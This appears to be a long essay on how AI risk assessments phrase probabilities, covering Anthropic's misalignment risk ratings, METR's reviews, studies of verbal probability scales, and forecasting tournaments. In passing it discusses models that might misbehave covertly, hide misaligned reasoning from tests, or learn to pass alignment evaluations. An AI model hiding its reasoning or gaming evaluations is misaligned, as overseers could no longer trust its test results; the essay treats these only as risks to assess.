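The factors for pervasive misalignment also depend on one another. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that such misalignment exists without its knowledge, and "somewhat likely" that the catastrophic effects would be mitigated if it did. Mowshowitz objects that in that case the company would by definition have failed to detect the misalignment, and would therefore be unlikely to have mitigated it. The estimate of the share left unmitigated has to assume that detection has already failed. SaferAI's experts made their numerical estimates this way, and an assessor who uses words can do the same by writing "unlikely even if the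 previous step has happened".

Even with the factors estimated this way, the US scale gives a result that is hard to reconcile with "very low" risk. "Very unlikely" means 5–20%. If we generously read "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as "likely", 20–45% of the harm remains. Multiplying these ranges gives 1–9%, and the only factor left is how likely the misalignment would be to cause a catastrophe in the first place. To reach "very low", Anthropic must either mean a much smaller probability by "very unlikely" or be relying heavily on that last factor.

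Anthropic supports its claim about pervasive misalignment with four separate arguments rather than a chain of steps. Its experience with earlier models and its testing of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately misaligned models and its review of how it trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from the four arguments that it is "very unlikely".

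It would be wrong to multiply these four probabilities, because they all concern the same event. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that the misalignment exists, and the four arguments, taken one at a time, would lower its probability to 30%, 30%, 40% and 40%. The odds are then 3 to 7 for the first two and 2 to 3 for the others. If the arguments are independent, the assessor can multiply these odds, because the starting odds were even:

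3/7 × 3/7 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/49

Odds of 4 to 49 are a probability of 7.5%, so "very unlikely" could be correct. Multiplying the probabilities would have given 1.4%. But if all four arguments rest on the same evidence, the assessor should stay at about 30%. Anthropic's wording is therefore justified only so far as the arguments are independent, and they are probably not fully independent, because the first claim, about covert misbehaviour, seems to matter to several of them.

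### When a developer and a reviewer agree

When two assessors agree, readers can end up more certain if the assessors use words than if they use numbers. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight experiments, with more than 7,000 participants, on how people combine advisers' forecasts. When two advisers gave numbers, people tended to average them, so 60% and 60% remained 60%. But when both advisers called an event "likely", people were more inclined to conclude that it was "very likely". They treated the second "likely" as another reason to expect the event, and became more certain than either adviser.

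The effect also appeared for probabilities below 50%, where agreement made people more certain that the event would not happen. It appeared for both real and invented events, and whether people saw the forecasts together or one after the other. It also affected consumers' decisions.

A policymaker who reads that Anthropic rates a risk "low", and that an outside reviewer agrees, may well conclude that the risk is very low. If both had written "1%", the policymaker would probably have stayed at 1%. This is an extrapolation, because Mislavsky and Gaertig studied words for probability rather than ratings of risk, but it seems reasonable.

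Combining two ratings should sometimes make a reader more certain than either rating would alone. Suppose a reader starts with a risk estimate of 10%, and two assessors with entirely separate evidence would each lower it to 5%. Together they should lower it to about 2.4%. If both assessors looked at the same evidence, they should lower it only to 5%. So the reader needs to know what evidence each assessor examined.

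METR reviewed Anthropic's August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR calls the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR as questioning the methods but affirming that the risk is low. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning but adds little separate evidence about the models, so a reader who has seen both ratings should still think "low".

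METR had more evidence for the 2025 pilot. It received unredacted drafts, samples of data from Anthropic's tests and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It also used its own measurements of how long a task Claude models can complete. Its agreement therefore deserved more weight in 2025 than in October 2026, but a reader could not tell this from the ratings alone.

### What METR asked for

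METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that even careful reviewers can use these words loosely. METR agreed in its executive summary that the risk was "low" and in its detailed conclusions that it was "very low". It may have meant the same thing both times. Ten months later, Anthropic treated the difference between those two ratings as important enough to announce.

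METR was much more exact about its disagreements and graded each problem by its effect on the conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one created real doubt about one of the claims, and a critical one was likely to affect the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, 9 minor and 3 significant issues remained, and none was critical.

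One disagreement made METR slightly less confident in the overall rating. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this didn't apply to simple reasoning, and that the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss. METR considered this unlikely and kept its rating. With numbers, it could have shown such a small change, for example by moving from 0.5% to 0.7%.

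METR asked Anthropic to explain which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. It also wanted to know which of the company's three reasons for thinking the model couldn't hide its reasoning mattered most. It suggested defining "complex" tasks more precisely, perhaps by their length. Anthropic could do all of this without stating a probability, and readers would then know which kinds of findings should change the rating.

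METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the evidence was generally clear but that more analysis would help in places. METR and Anthropic both rated the risk from automated research "very low", but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating. A policymaker who compared only the two ratings would have seen no disagreement.

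### The case for words

The best argument for verbal ratings is that the assessor may not have a stable number to give. If someone would answer 0.1% on Monday and 3% on Friday with no new evidence, publishing either figure would mislead readers, while "very low" at least doesn't look like a measurement.

There is good reason to think that many assessors are in this position. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. She argues that the evidence itself should be public, not that readers should settle for the assessors' judgment.

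Using numbers would not make a calculation reliable if its inputs are guesses. In the invented biology example, four rough estimates produced a very wide range, and an assessor who put numbers into Anthropic's formula might get an equally wide one. The formula can still be useful as a checklist, because using it requires the company to consider each kind of misalignment and each pathway.

Words also work well for comparisons. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its mitigation work to keep risks low. A policymaker could learn from this that risk was rising, without any percentages. Assessors can often judge that one model is riskier than another even when they can't put a probability on either.

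This defence works better for the individual judgments than for the final rating. To conclude that several terms add up to a "very low" risk, an assessor must have some idea of how large they are, even if only that each is more likely to be around 1 in 10,000 than 1 in 100. An assessor who can say that much can publish it as a rough range. Otherwise, they could still tell readers which term probably accounts for most of the risk, and how wrong the estimate of that term would have to be to change the rating.

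## How readers interpret words and numbers

Assessors can't control how readers interpret the word, range or percentage they choose. Psychologists have studied this by showing people official statements about climate change or national security and asking what probability the writers had in mind. Most participants came from the general public. One large study also included military officers and civilian officials, and measured what they would do as well as what they understood.

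### What readers thought the IPCC meant

In 2009 David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues published an experiment using sentences from IPCC reports, such as one about heat waves "very likely" becoming more frequent. Participants gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability they thought the authors meant. One group saw only the sentences, another could also consult the IPCC's probability scale, and a third saw the number range beside each phrase. The third group's answers came closest to the official meanings and were less concentrated around 50%.

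The team repeated the comparison in a nationally representative American survey, published in 2012. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) gives its main figures. Readers' average estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", a gap of 10 points. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" means at most 33% and "likely" at least 66%, a gap of at least 33 points. Only 21% of readers' best estimates fell within the official range when they saw the words alone. Giving them the scale made no real difference (19%), but printing the range in the sentence raised the figure to 30%.

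Readers' answers also depended on their ideology and their views on climate change. Someone who doubts the science can take "very likely" to mean 60% and so agree with the sentence without accepting the probability it was meant to convey. The combined format helped readers whatever their politics. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with statements about AI, but people hold strong views on AI too, and they can similarly interpret a verbal rating to fit their own opinion.

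The largest study followed in 2014, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarizes its almost 11,000 responses. Everyone read eight sentences. Half the participants had a link to the IPCC's scale, and the other half saw the range beside each phrase. These are the shares of estimates that fell within the official range:

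| Phrase | Scale available through a link | Range beside the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

The combined format of words and numbers helped most with the two extreme phrases, and it made readers' interpretations more similar across languages. But even when readers could see the numbers, they gave an estimate outside the range more than half the time. This may be partly because the IPCC's ranges are nested, and readers may not realize that "likely" also covers 95%.

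Budescu also thinks that the IPCC defined its words badly. People ordinarily apply "very likely" and "very unlikely" to much wider ranges of probability than the IPCC does. He and his colleagues based new ranges on how American participants used the words, then applied them to the answers of British and Australian participants. About 40% of the estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Redefining the words therefore improved agreement by about as much as printing the numbers did, although estimates are also more likely to fall within wider ranges. He recommends doing both, and letting authors print a narrower range when they have the evidence.

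### Why a table at the back is not enough

The US intelligence scale has bands that don't overlap, which should make it easier to understand. Wintle and colleagues tested it on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, who had signed up to hear about a larger research project. The participants read eight statements from US intelligence reports. For example, one said that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats:

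| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the full scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the reader points at the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

The overlap is the span that a reader's range and the official range share, divided by the span they cover together. "Very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. If a reader answers 1–15%, the ranges share 10 percentage points (5 to 15) and together cover 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

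This measure penalizes readers whose range is narrower than the official one, even if their range lies entirely within it. When a later analysis of the same data removed this penalty, agreement rose in every format, but brackets still had an advantage.

The link and the pop-up did little because many readers ignored them. Only 47% of those with a link clicked on it, and they did so for an average of two statements out of eight. In the 2014 IPCC study, readers clicked only one time in eight. Policymakers may be more diligent than online survey volunteers, but they are also busier, and an official who receives a single paragraph from a colleague won't have the scale.

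Wintle and colleagues only partly reproduced the IPCC studies' finding that readers interpret phrases as closer to 50% than the official scale does. Their readers did this with the most extreme phrases. But they took "unlikely" to mean about 29% on average and "likely" about 73%, both further from 50% than the midpoints of the official ranges. Differences in the scales, subjects and participants could all have contributed to the different results. It is safest to conclude that readers often depart from an official scale, and that the direction is uncertain until the particular phrase is tested.

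Phrases for the smallest risks are a particular concern in assessments of catastrophes. When Wintle and colleagues asked people what the phrases meant outside any context, respondents gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the scale's 1–5%. If an assessor uses that phrase for a risk of 1 in 1,000, readers may think the risk is dozens of times higher than the assessor meant.

Participants who were better with numbers agreed more closely with the scale, but the relationship was moderate, and education made no detectable difference. Training doesn't necessarily make interpretations consistent either. Weather forecasters learn to associate certain phrases with specific numbers, yet they vary as much as other people when they interpret those phrases in a different context.

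### Do the words add anything?

If putting a range beside a word helps readers understand it, the range alone might be enough. Researchers tested this in 2021 with NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. The 1,202 participants, Canadians and Americans from an online panel, read about a humanitarian crisis and an analyst's forecast that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or that half would die. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a range, or both. Everyone saw NATO's scale beforehand, but some of those who received only a word saw a version without numbers.

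Readers who received only a word barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", and the median estimate for each was close to 50%. Readers who received a numeric range distinguished the two much better, and adding a word to the range made no significant difference.

Many readers in the words-only group answered exactly 50%. About 11% of that group gave 50% as their lowest, highest and best estimates, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. For these people, 50% may have meant "I don't know". The scenario may also have encouraged the answer, because it described half of the civilians surviving or dying, and the words-only forecast contained no other figure. When the researchers excluded everyone who answered about 50%, the median for each word fell within NATO's range, though the estimates were still less extreme than those of readers who saw only the numbers.

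An average of 44% for "unlikely" can be misleading. Most readers may take the word to mean a chance of about 44%, or some may understand it well while others have no number in mind. Explaining the scale might help readers who take the word to mean about 44%, but those with no number in mind may need to see one.

The participants who saw NATO's scale without numbers are the closest comparison to readers of many AI risk reports, because they knew the order of the words but not the probabilities each one stood for. Their best estimates did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen the full scale and then read only a word. Publishing definitions once, at the start of a report, may therefore achieve little. Seeing the full scale first did improve agreement from 33% to 40% on one measure, which compared readers' whole ranges with the official one.

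Adding a word to a number can make readers' estimates of a risk less accurate. A study of information about a cancer treatment compared two formats modelled on patient leaflets: "common" followed by "up to 1 in 10", and "up to 1 in 10" alone. Readers overestimated the risk in both formats, but by far more when they saw the word. Regulators use "common" for side effects that many people would call fairly rare, so the word suggested a higher risk than the number did. If an AI developer described the risk of a catastrophe as "low (up to 5%)", the word might have the opposite effect and reassure readers more than a 5% risk should.

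### Severe outcomes and negative words

Readers interpret a probability word differently depending on the event it describes. If a doctor calls a complication "unlikely", people tend to assume a higher probability when the complication is death than when it is a mild infection. This may be because severe outcomes are more memorable, or because readers suspect that nobody would mention a terrible outcome unless it was likely enough to worry about.

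Knowledge of how often things happen can have the opposite effect. Readers take "rarely" to mean a smaller number for blindness than for headaches, because blindness is rarer. They have no familiar frequency to lower their estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI, so the severity of the outcome may have more influence. This is a guess, since the experiments concerned more familiar events. If it is right, readers who see a company call both a minor data leak and an epidemic "unlikely" could think the epidemic is more likely, even if the company meant the same probability for both.

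A phrase can also influence a decision without changing the number readers attach to it. "Unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening and why it might not, while "there is a small probability" directs attention to the event happening. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told some people there was "some possibility" that a medical treatment would help, and told others this was "quite uncertain". Nearly three times as many people in the first group endorsed the treatment, although a separate group had assigned the same probabilities to both phrases.

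An official probability scale doesn't remove the effect of wording. Britain's cyber security centre called fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 "unlikely", meaning about 25–35%. If it had instead called them "a real possibility", with the same range beside it, a reader deciding whether to pay for defences might well have been more willing to do so. Neither phrase is neutral. "A 25–35% chance" is probably closer to neutral, although "a 65–75% chance that nobody will manage it" describes the same forecast and would sound more reassuring.

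The direction of a phrase also affects how people judge the forecaster afterwards. When someone succeeds, people consider that person's forecast more correct and the outcome less surprising if the forecast called success "entirely possible" rather than "not quite certain", even when the two phrases stand for the same probability. An assessor who calls an attack "unlikely" could similarly lose credibility if it happened, even if the forecast was sound. Writing "30%" might remind readers that such events sometimes happen, but whether it would protect an AI assessor's reputation after a disaster is unknown.

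### How officials respond to numbers

Intelligence agencies have long worried that numbers look more scientific than the judgments behind them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, which had tried printing percentages in 1976, told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone using them to express likelihood. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) drew testable predictions from this worry. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, decision makers who see them should be more willing to take risks, more influenced by the analysts' judgments, or less interested in getting more information.

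The study included 407 officials at two American military colleges. Most were US officers around the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. The study also included 3,017 members of the public recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Participants read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local security forces. The probabilities appeared either as words or as percentages. In the middle version of the hostage story, for instance, the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, or there was a 65% chance that they were. Participants then rated their support for going ahead on a seven-point scale. These are the differences between those who saw numbers and those who saw words:

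| Participants | Proposals | Change in support with numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 208 officials | All three, in versions with better or worse odds | −0.10, too small to distinguish from chance |
| 199 officials at a second college | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three, in versions with better or worse odds | −0.45 |

Numbers made people more cautious in two of the three groups, and none of the groups became more willing to act. The evidence from officials is more mixed than the overall result suggests. In the first group, only one of the nine combinations of proposal and odds showed a significant difference. If numbers had no effect and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be 37%. But the difference appeared in the middle version of the hostage rescue, and the second group of officials responded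 the same way to the same story.

Numbers also made participants more willing to wait for further information, which is the opposite of what critics of numbers had predicted. Among the second group of officials, support for delay rose from 3.1 to 4.1 out of seven.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that explicit probabilities stop decision makers from glossing over uncertainty. The results may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers converted "likely" to 65%, but readers in the 2019 study of the US scale took the word to mean about 73%. If the officials interpreted it similarly, those who saw "65%" received worse news about the hostages than those who saw "likely", and so had good reason to be more cautious. This can't easily explain every result. Numbers also made members of the public more cautious about the pessimistic version of the rescue, in which the hostages had an "even chance"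 of being there, and readers interpret that phrase very accurately.

These results may not apply directly to AI, because the numbers in the hostage story described the chance that an action would work, whereas an AI assessment usually gives the chance of harm. A minister who sees a 2% chance of a biological attack could become more cautious about letting a company release its model, or decide that the risk is too small to justify new rules. The hostage story used chances of 50%, 65% and 80% for finding the hostages, so it gives little guidance on how officials would treat 2%. The finding about delay seems to apply better to AI, because a policymaker can usually ask for more tests.

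A second experiment found that using percentages worsened the usual overconfidence of people who produce estimates. The same 208 officials and another 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some chose from seven phrases and others gave percentages. The effect was especially strong among those who were least accurate. Friedman and colleagues had anticipated one possible reason. Someone who is fairly sure but not certain may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, whereas the phrase "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%. They think training could correct the problem.

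### Preferences and false precision

People tend to prefer words when they give an estimate and numbers when they receive one. In an extreme example, a study of US National Weather Service tweets found that 99.9% of the forecasts that expressed a probability used words. Words are easier to produce, and forecasters often doubt that the public can understand numbers. Some may also like that a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong.

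Analysts' reluctance to use numbers can fade with practice. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit printed numbers beside its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts resisted at first, particularly over percentages, because they feared readers would think someone had measured or calculated the figures. They got used to the numbers, and the head of the project reported that the unit paid more attention to its judgments as a result. This is one manager's account of one unit, but it concerns real intelligence reports rather than invented ones.

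A range should look less precise than a single figure, and readers understand ranges well. In the experiment with NATO's scale, the width of readers' own ranges averaged about 32 percentage points, close to the official 30. The experiment did not include a single figure such as 25%, so it did not test whether a range would make readers more aware of how little the analyst knew. The evidence is stronger for printing a range beside a word than for choosing a range over a single percentage.

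Friedman and colleagues tested for some possible harms of false precision. Participants who saw numbers felt slightly more confident about their decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Friedman and colleagues did not test whether readers overestimate the evidence behind a number. An official who asks for more information can still wrongly believe that the existing estimate came from a careful calculation.

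### How "more than 10%" lost its conditions

In September 2026, news outlets reported an AI researcher's estimate of the probability of human extinction. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and written on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, agreed and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

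Hubinger's estimate was his personal view of the minimum chance that all humans would die within ten years. He also said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about AI building more capable versions of itself. GDN Online pointed out that he had not explained how AI might wipe people out.

News outlets kept the 10% figure but often dropped or changed its qualifiers. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) presented a lower limit as the estimate, and its opening paragraph added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that was not in Hubinger's post. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" in its headline but omitted the ten-year timeframe. The headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy,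 2026) included the timeframe, but the page's title, which appears in browser tabs, was "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent", which makes one researcher's opinion sound like a company finding.

The period also changed in the retelling. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with a warning about "this decade", which was closer to Coxon's period than Hubinger's. A reader who applied Hubinger's 10% to the four or so years left in the decade would get about 2.6% a year, instead of the roughly 1% a year implied by his own period.

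The word "could" is also ambiguous. "A 10% chance that AI could kill all humans" might mean a 10% chance that it will do so, or a 10% chance that it will become able to. AI would need that ability to kill everyone, but might not use it. If there were a 10% chance that AI became able to kill everyone, and a 20% chance that it did so if able, the probability of extinction would be 2%. Hubinger appears to have meant a 10% chance of extinction.

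Headlines can also make different estimates look comparable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hubinger's figure alongside computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could include many outcomes that people would survive, so his higher figure doesn't show that he is more worried about extinction than Hubinger.

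Axios also noticed that people inside and outside AI companies interpreted the 10% figure differently. Among researchers, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. Most other people heard a safety warning, as they would if an aircraft maker gave its next generation of planes a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Both groups may be right about what matters to them. A very uncertain researcher can still sincerely consider 10% the best estimate, and a 10% chance of catastrophe is an enormous risk even if little evidence supports the figure.

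Jake Gold, a software engineer, thought that Hubinger should not have given a number at all. He argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. This objection is more about the authority that a job title gives to a guess than about precision, since "more than 10%" is hardly precise. Hubinger used the word "personally" to limit that authority, but a headline writer could easily cut it.

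A verbal warning might not have been clearer. Coxon's "could" was compatible with both a 1% chance and a 90% chance. Hubinger's number at least let people object that it was too high or too low. It also reached politicians quickly. According to a Sky News story carried by Gaydio, the former British minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments that Wednesday in a letter to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. He wanted a new international treaty on AI.

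The headlines show how journalists used the estimate, but not what readers concluded from it. Hubinger had put the number, the time period and the word "personally" in one ten-word sentence, and some headlines still separated them. An assessor who publishes a probability should therefore expect journalists to quote it without its qualifications.

### Nobody seems to have tested verdicts

There appears to be no published experiment on how readers interpret threshold verdicts such as "not reached" or "cannot be ruled out". Studies of probability words are only a partial substitute, because they test whether readers can guess the number an author meant by a word like "unlikely", and the author of "not reached" may not have had a probability in mind. Readers are also most likely to misread "not reached" as "safe", which is a different error from guessing the wrong number.

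Researchers could run an experiment using the invented biology test, on which a model scored 62 against a threshold of 70. They could tell one group of officials that the threshold was "not reached", give a second group the two scores, and tell a third there was a 5% chance that the model's true ability was above 70. They could then ask each group how likely a biological attack was and whether the government should pay for more screening of DNA orders. None of the three versions gives enough information to work out the probability of an attack, and a good reader would say so. If officials who saw "not reached" instead gave confident, low estimates, that would suggest they were treating the verdict as a statement about safety.

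Such a study would not have to be very large. With 199 officials and one short story, Friedman and colleagues could detect a difference of less than one point on a seven-point scale. Recruiting people who make decisions about AI would be harder, because there are fewer of them and they are not gathered at two colleges, as the officials in that study were.

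## What forecasting tournaments show about precision

Many people in intelligence doubt that an analyst can tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes Mark Lowenthal, who has three decades' experience in American intelligence, asking in a leading textbook what the difference is "beyond greater conviction". If analysts can't tell the two apart, they lose nothing by writing "likely" for both. Forecasting tournaments can test this, because the organisers collect percentages on hundreds of questions and check them against what happened.

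### How the Brier score works

Most tournaments score forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a government will fall, and it does. The same forecaster gives a 30% chance that two countries will sign a treaty, and they don't. The errors are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the average is 0.065. A perfect score is zero, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for the event and for its opposite, which doubles every score.)

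The squares give forecasters a reason to report what they really believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and reports p, the score to expect is:

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21

If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster gets the lowest expected squared error, 0.21, by reporting 30%. Reporting 10% or 50% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 0% raises it to 0.30. If the errors weren't squared, the expected error from reporting a probability p would be 0.3 + 0.4p. The forecaster would then do best by reporting 0%, so people would learn to exaggerate in a tournament scored that way.

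Forecasters also get better scores for telling likely events from unlikely ones. In a city where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. One who says 90% before the wet days and 10% before the dry ones gets a better score, 0.01.

### The tournament of 2011–2015

The best data come from a competition run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Five university teams gave probabilities on questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin every year, as its leaders report in Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

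The project recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them. It gave some an hour's training in probabilistic reasoning and put some in teams that shared information online. Each year it moved the top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters", who stayed accurate in later years, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky. When the project combined forecasts, it pushed the average towards 0 or 100%, because people who each have part of the relevant information often have enough between them to justify a more confident forecast than their average. Mellers and colleagues report that these methods produced forecasts 30% more accurate than those of professional analysts who could also see classified information.

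The volunteers were also well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that the volunteers were on average 65.4% sure of the outcome they considered most likely, and right 63.3% of the time. Their calibration was worst when they were most confident. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, and those made with complete certainty only 84%.

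### What rounding to words costs

Jeffrey Friedman, who also led the hostage-rescue experiment with military officers, worked with colleagues to measure what analysts lose when they replace percentages with words. Using the project's data, they analyzed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They included only people who had made at least 25 predictions in a tournament year.

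The researchers calculated each group's Brier score on each question, replaced every percentage with the midpoint of the band it fell in, and scored the forecasts again. On the US intelligence scale, 72% falls in the "likely" band (55–80%), so it becomes 67.5%. If rounding raised a group's score on a question from 0.160 to 0.200, they counted that as a loss of 25%.

They compared four schemes. One was the official US scale, and another divided the range into seven equal bands, as the National Intelligence Council did. A scheme with three bands stood for low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts and readers often confuse with likelihood. A scheme with two bands stood for phrases such as "we assess", which suggest only that a statement is more likely true than false. These are the average losses, with medians in brackets:

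| Scheme | Everyone | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US scale | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three bands | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two bands | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
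| Average Brier score before rounding | 0.153 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.093 |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that verbal scales consistently reduce accuracy, and that the best forecasters lose the most. The losses on the official US scale are too consistent to be chance, but small for most forecasters. Trained teams scored 28% better than untrained individuals, while keeping percentages instead of converting them to the scale's bands improved the typical score by about 1%. An agency that could do only one would gain more from training its analysts, but it could easily do both.

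The largest percentages in the table look worse than they are, because superforecasters' scores were already close to zero. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the 2% to the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, about 7%, raises the score nearly thirteenfold, to 0.0051, but both scores are good. The medians are a better guide to the effect of rounding on a typical question.

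The three-band result is a warning about AI risk ratings of "low", "medium" and "high" that are meant to express likelihood. It doesn't apply directly to capability verdicts such as "not reached".

Friedman and colleagues got broadly similar results on the value of precision for short-, medium- and long-range forecasts. To check whether precision helped only with easy questions, such as whether a leader would survive the last week of the month, they first excluded 109,240 forecasts that were both made in a question's last two weeks and within five points of 0 or 100%. They then divided the rest into three equal groups by how far ahead people had made them. The region and topic of a question also made little difference.

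Rounding had mixed effects on extreme forecasts. When superforecasters gave a probability in the lowest or highest of the seven equal bands, rounding made their scores 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, it made the average 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. When Friedman and colleagues used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, rounding improved the whole group's extreme forecasts. This fits Moore and colleagues' finding about certainty, since rounding an overconfident 100% to 93% improves the score whenever the event doesn't happen. The case for precision is therefore weakest for ordinary forecasters near 0% and 100%, where most estimates of catastrophe lie.

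Friedman and colleagues also calculated how many equal bands each forecaster could divide the probability scale into before adding more stopped improving the score. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bands. Training, teamwork and answering more questions were all associated with finer distinctions, but education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference. Kent's "poets" could therefore probably learn to use percentages if required to.

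The study didn't compare forecasters who answered in words with forecasters who answered in numbers, so it can't show whether people think differently when they answer in words. Rounding to the midpoint also assumes that readers know the official bands. Many readers interpret "unlikely" or "very likely" as probabilities well outside those bands, so words probably lose more information in practice than the study calculated.

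### The difference between 6% and 19%

A small loss of accuracy can still lead to an expensive mistake. An American analyst would call both a 6% chance and a 19% chance "very unlikely". If the event would cost $1 billion, the expected losses are $60 million and $190 million. A safeguard that costs $100 million and reliably prevents the event is worth buying only in the second case. A policymaker who knows only the official band and takes its midpoint of 12.5% would buy the safeguard in both cases.

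Yet rounding either figure to 12.5% adds only about 0.004 to the expected Brier score. The score depends on the forecast's error in percentage points, whereas an estimate of expected loss is off by the same factor as the probability. This difference matters more as probabilities get smaller. Reporting 3% for a risk of 0.1% adds less than 0.001 to the expected score but multiplies the estimated loss by 30.

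### Why good records say little about catastrophes

The tournament's questions were unlike a question about an AI catastrophe. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. According to Moore and colleagues, IARPA also avoided events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance because it thought these were too easy to predict. The Good Judgment results are therefore good evidence about forecasts of medium-sized chances over a few months, but little evidence about whether anyone can tell 1% from 0.1%.

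More data would help, but a forecaster would need a great deal of it. Suppose one assessor says a certain kind of disaster has a 1% chance in each case and another says 0.1%. They then watch 300 independent cases, and no disaster happens. The probability of this is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, if the second assessor is right, and 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if the first is right:

0.741 / 0.049 ≈ 15

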